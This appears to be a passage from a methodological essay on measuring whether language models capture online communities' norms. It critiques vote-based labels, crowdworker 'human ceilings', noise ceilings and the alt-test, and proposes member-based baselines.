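Gerard and Volkova tried to do without vote labels as well. Their method assumes that a community's usual replies show what it accepts. To score a possible reply x, a program:

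1. converts earlier posts and replies into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers;
2. finds the 150 earlier posts most similar to the new one;
3. measures how close x is to the replies those posts received.

The score is an average over those replies:

density(x) = (1/150) × Σ K(x, x_j)

Here x_j is one of the earlier replies, and K increases as x gets closer to x_j. The researchers then train a model to prefer replies with higher scores.

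On seven subreddits, the reply that the method scored higher also had more votes in 57% to 72% of pairs. On r/AskHistorians it matched the votes 72% of the time, close to the 74% for a model trained on vote labels, though there were only 164 test pairs. This is impressive for a method that uses no votes, but the test compares one behavioural trace with another. If visitors' votes distort the labels, matching them doesn't prove that the method captures the community's norm.

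The density score measures how typical a reply is. Cialdini and colleagues' experiment in a littered garage showed why typical behaviour can be a poor guide to what people approve of. An unusual answer that the regulars would love gets a low score because nobody has written one like it. The method also fails when every candidate is far from anything the community has posted. For one post about pharmacies that make their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, it ranked a sentence defining the keto diet above a confused reply that at least mentioned semaglutide.

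### Whose behaviour leaves a trace

Posting time is only one influence on how many people see a comment. Reddit can show highly voted comments first, so a comment that gets a few quick votes attracts more readers, who then give it more votes. Comparing later comments with earlier ones doesn't correct for this.

Vote totals leave out people who read without voting, although those people may follow the forum's norms whenever they post. The totals also include visitors' votes, which researchers can't filter out because Reddit doesn't release individual votes. Kumar and colleagues warn that adding up votes also treats each community as if its members all had the same preferences.

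Gerard and Volkova give the fullest warnings about traces. What stays up on a forum depends on its most active members, its moderators and the platform's design. People who left because they felt unwelcome have no influence on it, and a group that votes together can manipulate it. Their method would also reproduce a community's harmful norms. They say that acceptance isn't endorsement or consent, and that without proper governance the method is a tool for analysis and isn't ready for deployment.

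Lin and Wei suggest adding moderation logs to the votes. Removals would at least record that the forum rejected the grandmother story. But moderators may have missed a comment that stays up, and removals show what moderators enforce, which may differ from what the regulars expect of each other.

Gerard and Volkova designed their method for communities that can't afford to collect labels. But they recommend it only for stable communities with established norms and plenty of posts, and say that small, polarised or fast-changing ones still need explicit human supervision. Many of the communities without money for annotators are probably small, so the method may work poorly for many of the communities it was designed for.

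## What does a human ceiling set by outsiders measure?

A model that scores 40% on a community benchmark may be doing badly, or about as well as anyone could. To tell which, test-makers usually compare its score with a human score. When the community's regulars are hard to recruit, test-makers often use whoever is available. NLP researchers have long treated human scores like these as the level a model has to beat.

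### Crowdworkers as the human standard

In the year after the launch of GLUE, a set of nine tests of English understanding, the best model's average score rose from 70.0 to 83.9. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance in *Human vs. Muppet* to see how much room for improvement was left. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and excluded only those who got fewer than 65% of the practice examples right. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. The human average was 87.1. By early July 2019, a newer model had scored 88.4.

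Nangia and Bowman called their figure a conservative estimate, and two of the nine tasks show why. One is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 and BigBird, the best model at the time, scored 65.4. In earlier work, five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3. The students presumably had an idea of grammar closer to the one behind the answer key, so how close BigBird came to human performance depended on which people were tested.

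The other task asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BigBird was right 89.6% of the time and the crowdworkers 80.4%, although the crowdworkers surely understood the questions. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels because they couldn't see the material the dataset's makers had used. The models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. When the researchers trained BERT, an older model, on only 1,000 pairs, it scored 77.8%, below the crowdworkers. With 5,000 pairs, it scored 82.2%. So the human score on this task mostly measured how well people could learn the dataset's labelling conventions from a page of instructions and 20 examples.

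GLUE's harder successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), also took the majority vote of five crowdworkers, but admitted only those who had done at least as well as the median worker in training. Models soon passed that score too. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had produced such human scores and found that the comparisons were often unfair:

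- Models answered every question in a test, but people often answered a small sample. On one of the *SuperGLUE* tasks, people saw 3% of the questions.
- Some human scores came from a majority vote, some from an average of individuals, and one from comparing a single person's answers with those of two others.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour.
- Some answer keys were wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the key then gave "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it.

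A model may get the point that a careful reader loses on the shower gel question, because it can learn patterns in the answer key that are unrelated to the passage.

Tedeschi and colleagues contrast this with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov. They concede that bad comparisons don't prove people were still better than the models. Current models are far stronger than those were, but the objection to the human scores doesn't depend on how good the models are. It is more serious for community norms than for reading comprehension, since most adults can read a passage about shower gel but few have spent any time on a particular history forum.

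### The best score that noisy labels allow

Even a model that knew a forum's norms perfectly would not score 100%, because the people who write the reference labels make mistakes. The highest score that unreliable labels allow is called the noise ceiling. It depends on the labels, and any person or panel may score below it.

In a hypothetical forum, every item has one right and one wrong answer, and each regular gives the right one 90% of the time, with errors falling at random. If one regular writes the reference labels, a perfect model matches them 90% of the time. Another regular matches them when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If the labels come from the majority vote of three regulars instead, they are right 97% of the time and both scores rise.

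| Who writes the reference labels | Perfect model (noise ceiling) | Another regular | Majority of three other regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regular | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Majority of three regulars | 97% | 88% | 95% |

A model that scores 89% against the labels in the bottom row does better than a typical regular but could still improve by 8 points, so even a member's score isn't a ceiling.

Nobody can observe the 90% directly, but a test-maker can estimate it from how often two regulars agree. If A is their rate of agreement on yes/no items, and they are equally reliable and slip independently, each is right this often:

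r = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 82% gives r = 0.9. Cultural consensus theory uses the same correction for guessing, which fails in the same way if the regulars share a mistake.

Some disagreement reflects real differences in what the regulars expect. If 60% of them expect a kind of answer to be removed and 40% don't, two regulars picked at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer matches a random regular 60% of the time, which is the best possible score. It can therefore beat the regulars' average of 52% without any information that they lack.

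*CommunityBench* tested 17 models on 6,919 subreddits, asking them to pick the comment that each community preferred from about four options. The best model was right 40% of the time, and Lin and Wei conclude that models have a limited capacity to capture what communities prefer. That may be true, but the labels come from votes, which depend partly on when people posted and who happened to be reading. A longtime member might score 90% or 50% on the same task. The models also did worse on subreddits with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei link this to having less data about those communities, but fewer people may also vote there, which would make the labels noisier and lower the noise ceiling.

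### Two answer keys

Random labeling errors make every model look worse than it is. But outsiders tend to make the same mistakes as one another, and a model can learn to make them too.

Suppose a panel of the history forum's regulars and a panel of passers-by each write an answer key for 100 answers, marking whether the regulars would keep or remove each one. The two keys agree on 70 answers. On the other 30, which include the grandmother story, the passers-by misjudge what the regulars would do. A regular who didn't help write the regulars' key matches it on 90 answers.

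A company's model scores 75% against the regulars' key, which beats the human baseline if the humans are passers-by but is 15 points below the regular. Models with the same score may also make different kinds of mistakes. This one might be right on all 70 of the answers that the passers-by got right, and on only 5 of the 30 that they got wrong. Random guessing would get about 15 of those 30 right and the regular would get about 27, so this model has mostly learned to answer as a passer-by would. Another model with the same 75% might make its mistakes evenly and get 22 or 23 of the 30. A test-maker can distinguish these models by separately reporting the score on the answers where passers-by and the key disagree. She should have a few more regulars check those answers first, since some of the disagreements will be due to errors in the key.

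Things get worse if the passers-by supply the reference labels as well as the baseline. A model that matches the regulars' key with probability a, and whose errors have nothing to do with the passers-by's errors, matches the passers-by's key this often:

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

The first term covers cases where the model and the passers-by are both right. The second covers cases where both are wrong and therefore match, since there are only two possible labels.

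| Judge | Score against the regulars' key | Score against the passers-by's key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly aligned model | 100% | 70% |
| Regular who didn't help write the key | 90% | 66% |
| Model that is 80% right, with independent errors | 80% | 62% |
| Model that copies the passers-by | 70% | 100% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% |

The model that copies the passers-by is the worst of the three at following the forum's norms, but it gets a perfect score, so a developer using this test to choose a model would pick it. Training the perfectly aligned model to raise its score would teach it to get 30 answers wrong. Even among models with independent errors, a real improvement of 10 points raises the score by only 4.

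### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Some researchers avoid fixed ceilings and ask whether a model does a person's job as well as the person does. The best-known procedure is the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed for groups of at least three annotators. It works like this:

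1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the missing annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. The model beats that annotator if it does as well or better, within a margin, and the result is statistically significant.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

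The margin reflects how much cheaper a model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, who cost more. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with at least one prompting method.

This is fairer than comparing a model with a perfect score, which no person would get either. But the result depends on who the annotators are. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels in categories, the best possible model under this test always gives the annotators' majority answer. If the annotators are passers-by, a model would therefore score best by giving the answer most of those passers-by gave.

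The table shows the test's results for the two keys under three simplifying assumptions: regulars always agree with each other, passers-by always agree with each other, and there are many items.

| Annotators | Model that matches the regulars | Model that copies the passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| Three regulars | Passes | Fails |
| Three passers-by | Fails | Passes |
| One regular and two passers-by | Passes | Passes |
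| Two regulars and eight passers-by | Fails | Passes |

With one regular and two passers-by, both models pass even though they disagree on 30% of the answers. If the test leaves out a passer-by, the remaining regular and passer-by disagree on every disputed answer, so each model ties with the missing passer-by. With two regulars and eight passers-by, the model that matches the regulars beats only the regulars, so it fails.

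Passing a test against regulars doesn't mean that a model is as good as a regular, either. With a margin of 0.2 and three regulars who always agree, a model that got 15% of the answers wrong would pass if the test had enough items. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a company that wants cheap labels, but passing is weak evidence that the model follows the forum's norms.

Skewed labels can also help a model pass. In one dataset, experts rated the factual consistency of summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model whose ratings on that dataset hardly correlated with the experts' (0.12), passed on consistency because it gave the top score nearly as often. The other models prompted without worked examples gave it only about 30% of the time. Similarly, on a forum where the regulars keep nine answers in ten, a model that kept every answer could do well without recognising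 any bad ones. Giving rarer labels more weight, as Calderon and colleagues propose, would help.

The alt-test requires the same people to label all the items, but a forum's volunteers may only want to label a few each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement among the three labels falls. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than about 10%. Under standard prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

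One of those datasets contains photographs whose correct labels are known, and the average person got 94% of them right. Of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test works well when the annotators are competent. But these photographs show things that anyone can recognise, such as frogs, and Omar and colleagues warn that the test can't detect errors that a model shares with its human annotators.

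Omar and colleagues also simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. Real data gave a similar result. On 300 chatbot conversations that Americans had rated for safety, four models passed against the whole pool of raters. When the researchers tested the models against each of 13 demographic groups separately, only one passed for every group. The other three failed among Latino raters. A test-maker with enough regulars and passers-by could likewise run the test separately for each group.

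Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant of their main test for when only one expert is available, and this variant suits a forum better. The expert labels some items, and the test checks whether the model or a group of non-experts comes closer to those labels. If the expert is a regular and the non-experts are passers-by, passing would mean that the model can stand in for a regular better than a passer-by can. That is useful to know, but it is a much weaker claim than "better than humans". Calderon and colleagues warn that choosing weak non-experts makes any model look good, and that the procedure can't fully prevent this.

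### What an outsider's score is good for

An outsider score is still useful to a test-maker. If the passers-by had matched the regulars' key on 97 of the 100 answers, she would know that her test was nearly useless for measuring knowledge of the forum, because it contained little besides spam and good essays. A score of 70% is at least 20 points below the members' score, which leaves room for the test to measure that knowledge.

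Outsiders can also show how much of a norm someone can learn from the material in the test. If outsiders score 62% with no help and 70% after reading the forum's rules, reading the rules adds 8 points, and the remaining gap to the regulars probably depends on things the rules leave out. Comparisons with a model are harder to interpret, because it may have read years of the forum's threads in training. It might outscore people who read only the rules, even if it understands the rules no better than they do.

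Sometimes outsiders' opinions are the ones that matter. A museum that uses a model to answer visitors' questions about history may care more about whether the public finds the answers clear and inoffensive than about whether a forum's moderators would keep them. Members of the public are then the right judges, and the museum should describe the result as a measure of the public's reaction.

None of these uses makes the outsiders' score a ceiling. A model can easily exceed it, as models did on the Quora questions. That shows only that the model matches the key better than people who had little chance to learn it.

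Random inconsistency in an answer key does much less damage than a shared misreading. This weakens one defence of outsiders, which is that they are more consistent. The social work students in Chicago did disagree with each other less often than the local experts did. But suppose a careless regular writes the key and gets 20% of the answers wrong at random. Against her labels, the perfectly aligned model scores 80%, the model that is 80% right scores 68%, and the model that copies the passers-by scores 62%. The gaps are smaller, so the test needs more items, but the models are in the right order, whereas the passers-by's perfectly consistent key put the worst model first.

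Outsiders may also be more impartial. A moderator has a reason to defend her own removals, and regulars may go easy on their friends. Impartiality is an advantage when the judge can see everything she needs, for example when she only has to check whether an answer cites a source, but it helps less when she has to know what the regulars mean by a source. A test-maker can also make regulars more impartial by hiding usernames and earlier decisions from them.

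The better argument for outsiders is that their judgments sometimes hardly differ from members', as with the average toxicity ratings that Goyal and colleagues collected. An outsider score is then a cheap and reasonable substitute for a member score. But a test-maker has to collect members' labels to discover this, and similar averages aren't enough, because the two groups may still disagree about individual items. If members and outsiders both match the answer key 90% of the time, with independent errors, the test-maker needs about 600 items to have a good chance of showing that the two groups' scores are within 5 points of each other.

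### Better baselines

The most direct alternative is to leave out one member at a time and score her against the others. This tells the test-maker how well a single regular does, and the regulars' agreement also gives her an estimate of the noise ceiling. About 60 items are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap between a regular and the passers-by, if their errors are independent. To tell a model at 75% from passers-by at 70%, she would need about 1,250. (Fifty to a hundred items often suffice for the alt-test, partly because of its generous margin. Halving the margin from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly doubled the number needed.)

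The number of people also matters. If regulars' scores typically differ from their average by 8 points, the average of five regulars is uncertain by about 3.6 points and the average of twenty by about 1.8. Adding more items won't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from differences between people.

A second option is to ask a panel of members to predict how the rest of the group will answer, which is the right comparison for a model making the same prediction. This requires two sets of members, one to answer and one to predict. If 70% of all the regulars would object to an answer, a sample of 25 will typically miss that figure by 9 points and a sample of 100 by about 5, so even a perfect prediction would appear off by that much. Members can also share a mistaken belief about each other, as the men in Riyadh did, and a model that beats the panel may simply have avoided their mistake.

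Outsiders then provide the control. They should get the same items, instructions and reading material as the model, as far as that is possible.

| Baseline | What it measures | What it needs | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out member | How well one regular matches the others | Five to twenty regulars who label the same items, and at least 60 items | Each regular's score, their agreement and how long they have taken part |
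| Members' prediction | How well regulars know what the group will say | Ideally 100 regulars who answer and a separate panel of five or more who predict | The exact question and the size of both groups |
| Outsider control | How far someone gets without knowing the community | Five or more outsiders and the same items | What they read, how they were trained and any earlier contact with the community |

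A small forum may not have enough willing regulars for the second baseline, so the first is more realistic. Together with the control, it lets a test-maker place a model on a scale from outsider to member. In the example, passers-by score 70%, a regular scores 90% and the model scores 75%, which puts the model a quarter of the way up the scale.

Researchers often leave out the details needed to judge such a figure. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how NLP papers from 2023 to 2025 described their human evaluations of longer generated texts and found that many omitted important information, even though the review gave credit for any mention of an item, however thin. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers should report the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications,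 how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

These requirements would suit community norms well if "qualifications" included membership. A master's degree qualifies annotators for many tasks, but readers can't tell whether those annotators could judge the grandmother story without knowing whether they had ever read the forum. Tedeschi and colleagues also recommend publishing each annotator's labels along with their background, which would let other researchers recalculate the human score for the regulars alone.

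Even the cheapest of these baselines is too expensive for a benchmark that covers thousands of communities. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem for tests with hundreds of settings and suggest sampling some of the settings. A benchmark of 7,000 subreddits could recruit five regulars from each of 30 subreddits, including small and obscure ones, and publish members' and outsiders' scores for those 30. That would give a fair idea of how far models are from members overall, but a company that wanted to use a model on one of the other 6,970 would still have to ask that subreddit's regulars.
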